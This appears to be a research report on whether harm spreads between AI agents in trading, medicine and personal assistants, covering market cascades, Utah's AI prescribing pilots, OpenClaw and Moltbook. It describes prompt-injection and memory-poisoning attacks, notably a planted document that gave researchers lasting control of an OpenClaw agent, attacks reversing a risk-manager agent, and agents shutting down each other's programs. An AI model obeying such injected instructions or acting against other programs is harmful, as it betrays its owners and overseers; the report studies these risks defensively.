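3. The second fall triggers sales of 640 shares, and the price falls to £97.56.

Each fall is 0.8 times the one before, so the total approaches £1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = £5. The faulty agent's own sale accounts for £1 of this, and the other agents' reactions for £4. The figure of 0.8 works like a reproduction number for sales:

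feedback = price fall per share sold × shares sold per £1 fall

The feedback can rise above 1 even if the agents don't change. If buyers withdraw and selling 1,000 shares now lowers the price by £2, the feedback becomes 0.002 × 800 = 1.6. The first three falls are then £2, £3.20 and £5.12, and the price keeps dropping until the sellers run out of shares, buyers return or the exchange stops trading.

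Only the first agent in this cascade is compromised. The others are following their owners' rules, so the compromise has a reproduction number of zero.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented cascade of this kind took place in the E-mini, a US futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their joint report at length.

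At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's total market volume, at any price. If its sales led other firms to trade more, volume would rise and the program would sell faster. It sold all 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

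The firms that normally buy from sellers and resell soon afterwards could not absorb so much. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms together never held more than 6,000 contracts. Other buyers were also disappearing. Orders to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and 1,000 about five minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), a speech by Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation. As in the invented example, each sale now lowered the price much further.

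The fall spread to shares because traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, describes widespread disruption within minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. CME has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' timeline supports its account. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and were almost back to their earlier level by 3:08.

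Individual shares fared worse. Many firms' own automatic pauses started at different times, and some staff stopped trading because they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Procter & Gamble's shares fell 23%, and even at that price there were too few buyers to stop the fall before it reached 36%. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 level.

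Nanex, a market data company, disputes how much the large sale mattered, arguing that the seller never placed orders that would trade immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen, which found that half of the seller's orders were of that kind. If the regulators are right, stopping the selling program at 2:31 would probably have prevented a crash of that size, so the harm spread from one program to others. But the selling program was working as its owner had set it up.

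### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the US broker Knight Capital malfunctioned. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an update that a technician had installed on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, and eventually lost more than $460 million.

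No automatic limit stopped the software. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that could not block orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The trading ended only when Knight stopped sending orders. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to have such controls (SEC, 2013).

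Knight's trading gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. But Knight bore most of the loss, and the SEC describes no chain of failures at other firms.

One reason may be that Knight's errors largely cancelled out across the market. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others, a net purchase of $0.35 billion. In the flash crash, the fund only sold, disposing of $1.9 billion of contracts in 13 minutes. How badly an agent malfunctions is therefore a poor guide to how far the harm will spread. The direction of its trades and the number of willing buyers may matter more.

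Neither event involved a language model. They are strong evidence about the market AI agents would trade in, but not about how such agents would behave.

### How far firms let language models trade

Banks and funds appear to give language-model agents little power to trade so far. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence of advanced AI in core trading and investment. Firms had mostly judged that the gains weren't worth the risk because the systems were too hard to interpret and predict. In June, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden also said in *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but she warned that this could change quickly.

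Regulators worry most that many firms' agents will react in the same way. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI trading strategies could lead firms to hold similar positions and amplify a shock. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators across countries, had raised the related danger of firms relying on the same few models. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also listed herding, where traders follow one another, among the most commonly cited risks of generative AI in capital markets that year. In June 2026 the FSB began consulting on good practice for firms that adopt AI.

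A firm may also have too little reason to prevent such a cascade. The Bank's committee points out that a firm gets the benefits of its own agent but bears only part of the cost if markets become more prone to sharp moves.

These warnings are about what could happen, and none includes an example of a market fall that language-model agents caused. Firms also crowded into similar positions long before they had such agents. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, some hedge funds sold out of positions they held in common, and their net borrowing against UK government bonds fell by £19 billion, or 21%, but the market absorbed the selling.

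Existing rules cover AI unevenly. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms and monitor them in real time, according to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026). The EU's securities regulator also holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they get from suppliers. But US bank regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing models excludes agentic AI.

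The Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. *Project Logos* (2026) aims to find out what makes the agents act alike, and was still under way in June. According to The Star, the Bank of England rejects a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

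### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If agents' errors were independent, one agent's mistaken sale would often meet another's mistaken purchase. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this by giving seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and compared what was left. The variance of the average remainder across N models is:

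variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance for a single model and ρ is the average correlation between two models. The first term shrinks as more models take part, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues measured σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010. The average of eight models would therefore have a variance of about 0.0114, compared with 0.0026 if they were independent, so much of the benefit of using different models is lost.

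More capable models were more alike, and models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Firms that buy from different AI companies may therefore be using more similar models than they think. But the 21 pairs compared all came from the same seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent observations would be.

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade one share in a simulated market with traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the agents reached the same correct view, and the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced the random traders.

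The result reversed when, in every round, every agent read commentary with the false claim that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than its displayed value. With only agents in the market, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time.

This was an extreme test. All the commentary told agents to trade on the lower value, every agent in a run used the same model, and no better-informed traders were present to profit from the mistake. The size of the error therefore doesn't predict how large it would be in a real market. The failure also had a common cause, because the agents all read the same commentary and disconnecting one would have left the others still reading it.

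Other experiments are more reassuring. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language-model traders relied more on a share's underlying value than people do, and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. Ren and colleagues describe Federal Reserve experiments in which agents herded less than people, although they did herd when told to maximise profit. However, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents produced bubbles as optimism spread among them, and another study found that models copy an analyst's rating even when it is fake.

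These findings may be compatible. Agents could be less likely than people to copy other traders but more likely to interpret the same text the same way. In that case, a false report on a widely used news service would be more dangerous than one agent's strange trades. Nobody has tested which tendency is stronger in a live market.

### Can one trading agent compromise another?

An order on an exchange consists mainly of a price and a quantity. It can mislead another agent about what a share is worth, but it has no room for a written instruction, so it can't carry a prompt injection. In the E-mini market, traders also can't see who placed an order. To compromise an agent at another firm, a trading agent would need a second channel, such as social media, a research note or a chat service.

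In the closest experiment in Ren and colleagues' survey, a trading program controlled a language model's posts on a simulated social network. It learned to manipulate another trader that traded on the network's sentiment, raising the program's profit by about 50%. The second trader acted on bad information, but nothing suggests that it then misled a third. In a separate test with fake financial news, about 27% of the false items changed what the agent traded.

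Inside one firm, agents have more ways to affect each other. Some experimental systems are organized like a trading desk, with analyst agents, a trader and a risk manager that exchange messages. When researchers attacked the risk manager in such a system, they reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. Systems in which agents voted also failed once most of the voters were compromised. The risk manager result shows how much can depend on one agent, but the researchers compromised the agents directly, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a compromise would spread unaided.

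Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination between firms' agents in a live market. Real events provide strong evidence that sales can trigger further sales, but there is almost no evidence that one firm's trading agent can take over another's.

### Crypto trading agents

Agents already trade cryptocurrency with real money, often with less supervision. In a public contest called Alpha Arena, six leading models traded crypto perpetuals, which are futures contracts with no expiry date. Each model chose its own trades, their size and how much to borrow. Most lost money over the short season, and Ren and colleagues report that the models' stated confidence did not predict their results. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that crypto agents act with high autonomy, though some of those trades may have been simulated.

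Borrowing makes the price feedback stronger. If an agent puts down £1,000 and borrows to hold £10,000 of a coin, a 10% fall wipes out its deposit. Platforms usually sell such a position automatically before that happens, so the agent can't choose to wait. The sale lowers the price further and can trigger forced sales of other borrowers' positions.

Corrupted memory is another danger for agents that run unattended. In an experiment called TradeTrap, researchers altered one part of a trading agent at a time, such as its memory or its record of its holdings. Small changes led to very concentrated bets and heavy losses without triggering the risk controls, and the false memories persisted from one session to the next.

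Ren and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why such memories are hard to clean up. An agent reads a false headline about the chipmaker NVIDIA on Monday and saves the belief that the company's prospects are good. It buys shares based on that belief on Wednesday and again on Friday. Deleting the headline would not help, because the agent now relies on the saved belief. Someone would have to find that belief and every decision based on it.

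Some experimental systems also deliberately pass updated beliefs from one agent to others. But TradeTrap's findings concern an agent's own later trades and do not show a false memory spreading between independently owned crypto agents.

In Reid and colleagues' terms, a regulated exchange is a federated system because its members accept common rules and the exchange can halt trading. Some crypto markets are closer to an open environment. On a decentralised exchange, where software completes trades on a public blockchain, there may be nobody who can stop trading or reverse a payment. The public transaction record makes it easier for outsiders to trace what an agent did, but only after the money has moved.

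### How well would the brakes work?

Trading halts have the best record. After the flash crash, the SEC approved pauses for any large company's stock that moved 10% or more within five minutes, and exchanges had used them for about a dozen stocks by October 2010. Pausing all firms at once also avoids the confusion of each firm stopping at a different time.

A halt works well when buyers are temporarily missing, as they were in 2010. It may do less against an error that all the agents share, because they could read the same false report during the pause and return with the same orders. Breeden has raised the possibility of kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Stopping only the AI agents would be riskier, because some of them might be the remaining buyers.

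**Pre-trade checks and position limits** act before an order reaches the market. A working version of Knight's $2 million limit could have stopped its software almost immediately. Such checks work better as separate software than as instructions to the language model. In one test that Ren and colleagues describe, an agent without safeguards accepted all 36 unauthorised actions, and one with rules in its instructions still accepted 20. When separate software had to authorise each trade, it blocked every unauthorised action and allowed all eight legitimate trades. The test was small, but it suggests that a firm can contain a compromised agent without making its model immune to manipulation.

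However, these checks apply to one firm at a time. If 100 agents at different firms may each sell £1 million of a share, they can sell £100 million together without breaking a limit. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, points out that rules requiring some firms to keep offering to buy and sell can help. The E-mini market had no such rule in 2010.

**Clearing** makes one firm's losses less likely to bankrupt its trading partners, because a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and pays if one of them can't. But the clearing house demands larger deposits when prices move sharply, and firms may have to sell assets to raise the money, which can add to a sell-off.

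None of these brakes removes the dependence on common suppliers. An AI company can update a model while firms are using it, so a firm may be trading with a version it never tested. If the company's service failed, many agents might stop buying at once, much as firms did in 2010. Breeden wants regulators to assume that simultaneous disruption at several firms is now more likely, and cites the faulty CrowdStrike security update of 2024 as an example.

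Language models usually need seconds to respond, so speed is less of a concern than with older trading programs, which can act within thousandths of a second. But the program that set off the flash crash wasn't especially fast either, since it set its pace by the previous minute's trading. Halts can interrupt such a program within seconds, whereas finding out what went wrong takes much longer. Berman's team needed three months to collect and analyse the data on share trading from one afternoon. AI agents would be even harder to investigate, because rerunning a decision may give a different answer. In one set of tests, leading models made the same decision again only 50% to 96% of the time when given identical information.

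## How isolated are agents in medicine?

Medical agents affect one another mainly through patients' records, when one agent reads what another wrote earlier. Unlike trading agents, they have no common price to react to. An agent's decisions also usually pass through a doctor or pharmacist before they reach a patient. These conditions should keep a compromise from spreading far, but a single wrong prescription can do permanent harm.

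### What medical agents do

The most familiar medical AI tool listens to an appointment and drafts the notes, which the doctor corrects and signs. More than 150 clinicians a month used one at University of Utah Health in 2024, and it documented over 10,000 visits that May, according to Bruce (2024), in *How University of Utah Health physicians fell in love with AI*. Pennic (2026), in *Utah Becomes First State to Approve AI System for Prescription Renewals*, gives a 79% adoption rate for such tools but cites no source. A tool that only drafts notes isn't an agent in the sense Reid and colleagues use, but it could still help spread harm, because agents that prepare bills or insurance forms may read its notes.

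Hospitals can also use agents to book appointments, prepare bills, sort patients' messages by urgency and ask insurers to approve treatment. There seems to be no public count of how many do. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, medical agents mostly fetched records when a person told them to.

Prescribing is a much smaller use, but the public evidence about it is better. State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration told the Associated Press (2026) in July that it had not authorised any AI chatbots. Utah can waive its own rules for a company during a limited trial, and it publishes the terms.

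### How Utah loosens its checks

Doctronic's AI has handled requests to renew prescriptions in Utah since January 2026. It questions the patient, checks which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, and recommends whether to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists two more companies with renewal pilots, Legion Health and August AI.

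On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI may choose only treatments that go on the skin, and it must refuse or refer severe cases and pregnant patients.

Each pilot starts by requiring doctors to approve every prescription, then relaxes that requirement in stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla's stages, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's plans.

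| Company | What the AI prescribes | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | A doctor reviews every renewal, for at least 250 in each group of drugs | Doctors check 10% of cases | Random sampling |
| Legion Health | Renewals of some psychiatric drugs | A doctor reviews the first 250 requests and must agree with over 98% | Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with over 99% | Monthly random sampling |
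| Nolla Health | New prescriptions for acne | Two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly, up to 500 patients | Doctors check 10% each month, plus every side effect or referral |

The important change is that a doctor can block a bad prescription in the first stage, but in the second finds out only after the pharmacy has received it. The pharmacist can still refer the prescription to a doctor at the company. Nolla's first stage must last at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so the third can't begin before 28 December.

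A 10% sample is much more likely to include a widespread fault than a rare one. Suppose an AI issues 300 prescriptions in a month and three are wrong. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If a faulty update makes 30 of the 300 wrong, the chance of including at least one is about 96%.

Small first stages can't rule out rare harm either. If none of Nolla's first 100 patients suffers a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

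Doctronic was still in its first stage in August. Fierce Healthcare reports that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor agreed with most of the rest, bringing the share approved by at least one doctor to 97%. Neither doctor approved the remaining recommendations, which amount to about two in every 100 requests. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in nearly a third of them.

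These are the company's own figures, and the state has started an independent review. According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If that also holds for psychiatric drugs, Legion's thresholds of 98% and 99% may be higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other. A company could then meet them because its reviewers have stopped looking closely.

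In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the first pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the pilot continued. The board and the state have since formed a joint working group, and board members took part in planning the acne pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

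### What agents learn from the record

Doctronic's AI can decide with much less information than a patient's own doctor has. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a dispensing record from Surescripts with the full patient record. Surescripts is a company that carries prescription data between doctors and pharmacies. The full record adds test results, allergies and hospital letters. A letter may show that a hospital stopped a drug even though the prescription still looks active.

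The office considered making access to the full record compulsory, but in May it recommended that Doctronic ask each patient to link a record or book a free video appointment, and let patients refuse both. Compulsory access would have shut out many people who have no regular doctor, a group that makes up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

Linking the full record makes the AI better informed but less isolated. A dispensing record is mostly drug names, doses and dates, so it leaves little room for a prompt injection, as does an order on an exchange. A full record also contains letters and notes by many people and, increasingly, by AI tools, which leave more room for one. The memorandum doesn't discuss this risk. The link is probably still worth having, because overlooking that a hospital has stopped a drug is a far more common mistake than obeying a planted instruction.

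Renewal agents at different companies might also affect each other through the dispensing record. Doctronic and Legion both cover some psychiatric drugs. If one AI wrongly renewed a drug, another could treat the pharmacy's record as evidence that the patient takes it. This is an inference from how the systems work, and there is no known case.

Hospitals share patient records inconsistently. By 2021 about 96% of general hospitals and 78% of doctors' offices in the US used certified electronic records, but the memorandum cites frequent mismatches in drug lists when patients move between hospitals, clinics and pharmacies. Poor sharing stops some false entries from spreading, but it also stops corrections.

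### One false entry

In an invented example, a doctor tells Mrs Hall to stop taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, because her potassium is low, but the note-taking tool writes that she should continue. Several people could catch the mistake.

1. Her doctor reads and signs the draft. This is the best chance, because the doctor remembers the conversation.
2. Months later a renewal agent finds the drug on her list and asks whether she still takes it. Mrs Hall could correct the list, but she takes five drugs and may confuse their names.
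3. A second doctor reviews the agent's recommendation. This doctor wasn't at the appointment and may see only what the agent collected.
4. The pharmacist may notice that nobody has collected the drug for months, and call the doctor.
5. Mrs Hall may recognise the box at home and leave it closed.

Five checks give less protection than they seem to, because the second doctor and perhaps the pharmacist start from the same false list. Doctronic's results have the same limitation, because the doctors judged whether each renewal was right given the information the AI had gathered, and so could have approved one based on a false history.

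A blood test would be a more independent check, because it measures Mrs Hall's potassium whatever her record contains. In May, the office proposed that Doctronic require, for chlorthalidone, a recent blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit to a doctor at 90 days.

A hospital has copied the list into its own system, where a billing agent and another note-taking tool read it. None of these agents is compromised, but each acts on bad information. If Mrs Hall's doctor later corrects the list, the hospital's copy may stay wrong.

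An erroneous entry could persist for years, giving it time to spread even if agents rarely copy it. Suppose agents read each copy eight times a year, and 5% of those readings produce another copy that agents will read. Each copy then produces 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 new ones a year. The error dies out if each copy is deleted within a year, but it keeps spreading if copies last three years, because each then produces 1.2 more.

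But all the copies concern Mrs Hall, and a false fact about one patient can't easily change another patient's treatment. A wrong bank account in a shared address book, by contrast, affects everyone who pays that supplier. Dividing records by patient therefore helps keep false facts from spreading widely. It is less effective against a prompt injection, which could include instructions to alter other patients' records, or against a compromised agent that writes in thousands of records.

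### When an insurer's agent answers

In medicine, agents from different organisations are most likely to interact when a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment. US insurers often require this approval before they will pay. The clinic's agent can gather the evidence from the patient's record and send the request, and the insurer's agent can check it against the insurer's rules.

An error could travel over this link in either direction. If Mrs Hall's record wrongly shows that a cheaper drug failed, the insurer may approve an expensive one she doesn't need. If the insurer misreads the request and refuses it, another agent at the clinic may record that she is not eligible. The clinic can't inspect the insurer's agent, so the two would have to trace the mistake from separate logs.

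A clinic's agent and an insurer's agent also have conflicting instructions, because the clinic wants the treatment paid for and the insurer wants to avoid unnecessary costs. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, agents shut down each other's programs, but those agents shared machines. The clinic's and insurer's agents don't, so they would be more likely to exchange requests and refusals until a person stepped in.

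Such exchanges are probably still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, among others, and found few deliberate connections between agents. Even if many clinics used agents to prepare requests and many insurers used software to sort them, the two might not form a system that runs unattended.

### When a common supplier failed

The worst known failure of shared medical infrastructure was the attack on Change Healthcare, which didn't involve AI agents. Change, part of UnitedHealth Group, handles bills and insurance claims for hospitals, doctors and pharmacies across the US. On 21 February 2024 a criminal group locked its systems with ransomware, which encrypts data so that the owner can't use it. UnitedHealth Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the company disconnected Change's systems to protect its partners and patients, and believed the problem was specific to Change.

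The US Department of Health and Human Services reported on 19 April, 58 days later, that the attack was still disrupting care and billing nationwide (HHS, 2024). The data theft reached even further. Change's first official report, in July 2024, listed 500 people as affected, the minimum for the department to publish a breach. By August 2025, according to The HIPAA Journal, the figure on the department's website was 192.7 million, more than half the US population.

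HHS describes the magnitude of the attack on Change Healthcare as unprecedented, but hospitals and pharmacies suffered mainly because they lost a service they all used, rather than because the malware spread to them. Disconnecting Change may have kept the malware away from them, but it also cut off the service. Quick disconnection can limit an outbreak among customer service agents with little disruption, but in medicine it can hurt patients when a hospital has no other way to get a claim approved or paid.

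The second case was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled computers running Microsoft's software. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) described varying effects on hospitals across the country that day. This was a common-cause failure, so disconnecting the first hospital to fail would not have protected the others.

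Agents at many hospitals could fail in the same two ways if they shared a model, a cloud service or a medical records company. A hospital can prepare for that by keeping a second supplier or practising working on paper. In neither case did one hospital's failure cause the next, so these cases are not evidence that one hospital's agent would compromise another's.

### Tests of medical agents

An outside team tested how Doctronic's AI handles people who try to misuse it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that the team found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that fixed blocks would prevent the release of controlled drugs. It had received no reports of serious safety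 incidents.

The office's summary gives no success rates, and its reassurance concerns typical users, who aren't trying to break the system. At that stage, a practitioner had to authorise every renewal, including any that resulted from manipulating the AI. The same flaw would matter more in the second stage, when the AI can send renewals straight to a pharmacist.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Those tests can measure the AI's accuracy on similar cases, but accuracy on ordinary patients is weak evidence of how an AI reacts to text written to mislead it.

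Both companies' tests involved only an AI and its own patients. To test whether harm spreads between agents, researchers would put one false entry in a simulated record, have several agents work from the record, and count how many acted on the entry and how many copied it. Wu and colleagues tested harmful tasks handed from one agent to another. Their test comes closer because its scenarios included medical communication, but the scenarios didn't model any real hospital.

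### Few links and severe harm

The reproduction number for compromised agents in medicine is probably well below 1 today, because the agents have few direct links to each other and people approve most of their actions. This number doesn't measure harm to patients, and an agent could harm 50 of them without compromising any other agent.

Some mistakes are also hard to undo. Doctronic's list has included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. In May, the office proposed that before each renewal the AI ask about signs of bleeding, recent or planned invasive procedures, and any newly started drugs, such as aspirin, that interact with these two. The AI would pass any worrying answer to a doctor. The state has also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello of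 Stanford Law School considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to many more.

Utah requires companies with new-prescription pilots to report a severe side effect, data breach or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing alone, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. This stops new errors quickly but doesn't retrieve medicines patients already have. If the AI wrongly issued 90-day renewals, fixing the error means finding each patient and telling them to stop taking the medicine.

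It is fairer to compare these pilots with the care patients actually get than with perfect human care. The memorandum describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of renewal requests, giving each limited attention. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists give emergency refills without a doctor's approval. An AI that asks every patient the same safety questions could catch errors that a hurried doctor misses. Patients can also be harmed when they can't get a renewal. The case for requiring a doctor's approval is therefore strongest for drugs that can cause serious harm, and weaker for drugs such as acne cream.

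The larger risk to medical agents' isolation is that they need more connections to be useful. Fadul hopes to extend Nolla's approach to other conditions, such as urinary infections and influenza, which would involve test results. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle points to a US government programme to build agents that manage heart disease, according to Fierce Healthcare. Such an agent would need to read blood tests, hospital letters and instructions from several doctors, far more than a renewal agent reads now.

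*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Utah's contract with Nolla, lets the company share patients' data only with recipients such as its technical suppliers, pharmacies, treating doctors and auditors. The company must keep its test systems separate from the ones patients use. But Nolla may send the data to anyone the patient chooses, including people or companies outside medicine. A patient could have it sent to a personal AI assistant that also reads email and browses the web.

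## Do personal assistants on the open internet pass harm to one another?

A personal assistant has far more contact with strangers than a medical agent does. It may read its owner's email, browse the web, install add-ons that anyone can publish, and exchange messages with other people's agents. Harm can therefore reach it in many ways, but there is much less evidence that the harm then spreads to other assistants.

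### How these assistants differ from company agents

The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular in January 2026. People run it on their own computers and give it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Reid and colleagues describe OpenClaw agents that check in to flights, deal with customer services and manage personal accounts.

A company usually limits an agent to one job, but an OpenClaw agent may have access to its owner's email, calendar, files and cryptocurrency wallet. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore do a lot of damage. The agent also keeps notes and standing instructions between tasks, so a compromise can outlast the conversation that caused it.

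Owners can add abilities by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions that may include code. By mid-2026 the official collection, ClawHub, held more than 56,000 skills, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026). Several other assistants use the same collection, so a malicious skill can reach people who have never used OpenClaw.

No organisation can switch all these agents off, so they belong in the tier of open environments. OpenClaw's developers can publish a fix, but each owner has to install it. The security company Imperva found that OpenClaw mixed text from shared contact details with the owner's instructions. OpenClaw fixed this, according to The Hacker News (2026), but Imperva found the same weakness in other assistants, which needed their own fixes. Microsoft Scout, a product built on OpenClaw's technology, adds controls for a company's administrators, but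 people who run OpenClaw at home have no administrator to step in.

### How one document gave an attacker lasting control

*OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes a test by Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity. An OpenClaw agent read a document containing a prompt injection, then opened a new chat channel to the researchers. They used the channel to give the agent orders as if they were its owner, and had it copy and delete files. The attack didn't need a software flaw, because OpenClaw lets an agent add chat channels and doesn't firmly separate what it reads from what its owner tells it.

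The researchers also changed the agent's standing instructions, so they could keep control even after somebody closed the chat channel. An owner who removed the unfamiliar channel might wrongly think the agent was repaired. A longer time until repair raises the reproduction number, but Zenity Labs tested only one agent and did not test whether it would compromise another. Zenity Labs had also set up both the agent and the document.

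### How many agents took part in Moltbook?

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Many of its members were OpenClaw assistants. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the site in March.

Moltbook soon advertised 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, an average of 88 agents each (*Hacking Moltbook*). Anyone could register agents in bulk, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of activity.

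Other researchers counted active agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counts agents that posted or commented, and *When Agents Talk* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counts accounts that posted. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* counts the internet addresses from which agents followed a harmless link in the researchers' posts.

| What the source counted | Number | Source |
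|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Human owners of those agents | About 17,000 | Wiz |
| Accounts that posted in the first 17 days | Over 39,500 | 10a Labs |
| Agents that posted or commented over nine days | 27,269 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Addresses that followed the test link in under a week | Over 1,000 | Zenity Labs |

The last figure is only a rough guide to the number of agents. Agents can share an address or use several, and many probably never saw the link because new posts dropped out of view within minutes. Zenity Labs concludes that it saw hundreds of active agents, far fewer than the site's image suggested.

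People were also behind many of the posts. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, estimated how many by looking at timing. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, so if its owner leaves it alone, it should post at fairly regular intervals. Li measured:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average shows how regularly it posts. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li took a result below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting alone, and one above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15% were below 0.5, 55% were above 1 and 30% were in between.

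The method can misjudge individual accounts, because an agent may post irregularly when it has little to say, and a person can schedule posts. But it helps check the stories that made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding a religion or declaring hostility to humans. Li traced six of these themes and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. If a person told an agent to write a post, the post is not evidence that another agent influenced the one that wrote it.

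### What security failures did researchers confirm?

On 31 January, Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's whole database. It held the login tokens of all 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys for OpenAI's services, so the failure also exposed accounts outside Moltbook.

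The ability to change posts was probably the greater danger to other agents, because an attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post that agents were already reading. Wiz edited one post to prove that it could. Moltbook closed the last gap just over three hours after Wiz's first message. Wiz describes no attack that used the open database, but another researcher had found it independently, and others may have too.

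Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's token. Its operator couldn't switch off the agents, but it could cut every link that ran through the site.

Moltbook could also have become a source of harm because it was a hub. According to Zenity Labs, it directed connected agents to fetch instructions from the site every 30 minutes. An attacker who controlled those instructions could, within half an hour, have reached every agent that followed this routine, without any agent passing the harm on.

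### Did any instruction spread from agent to agent?

Attackers tried to influence agents on Moltbook. 10a Labs used a language model to sort 228,684 posts and classed 3,378 of them, or 1.5%, as explicitly malicious. Some were attempts to steal credentials or get agents to install untrusted add-ons. 10a Labs also gives a broader figure of 18% for harmful posts, but most of those are insults or manipulative language, and the company warns that it may have overcounted manipulative language. It did not check whether agents acted on any of the posts.

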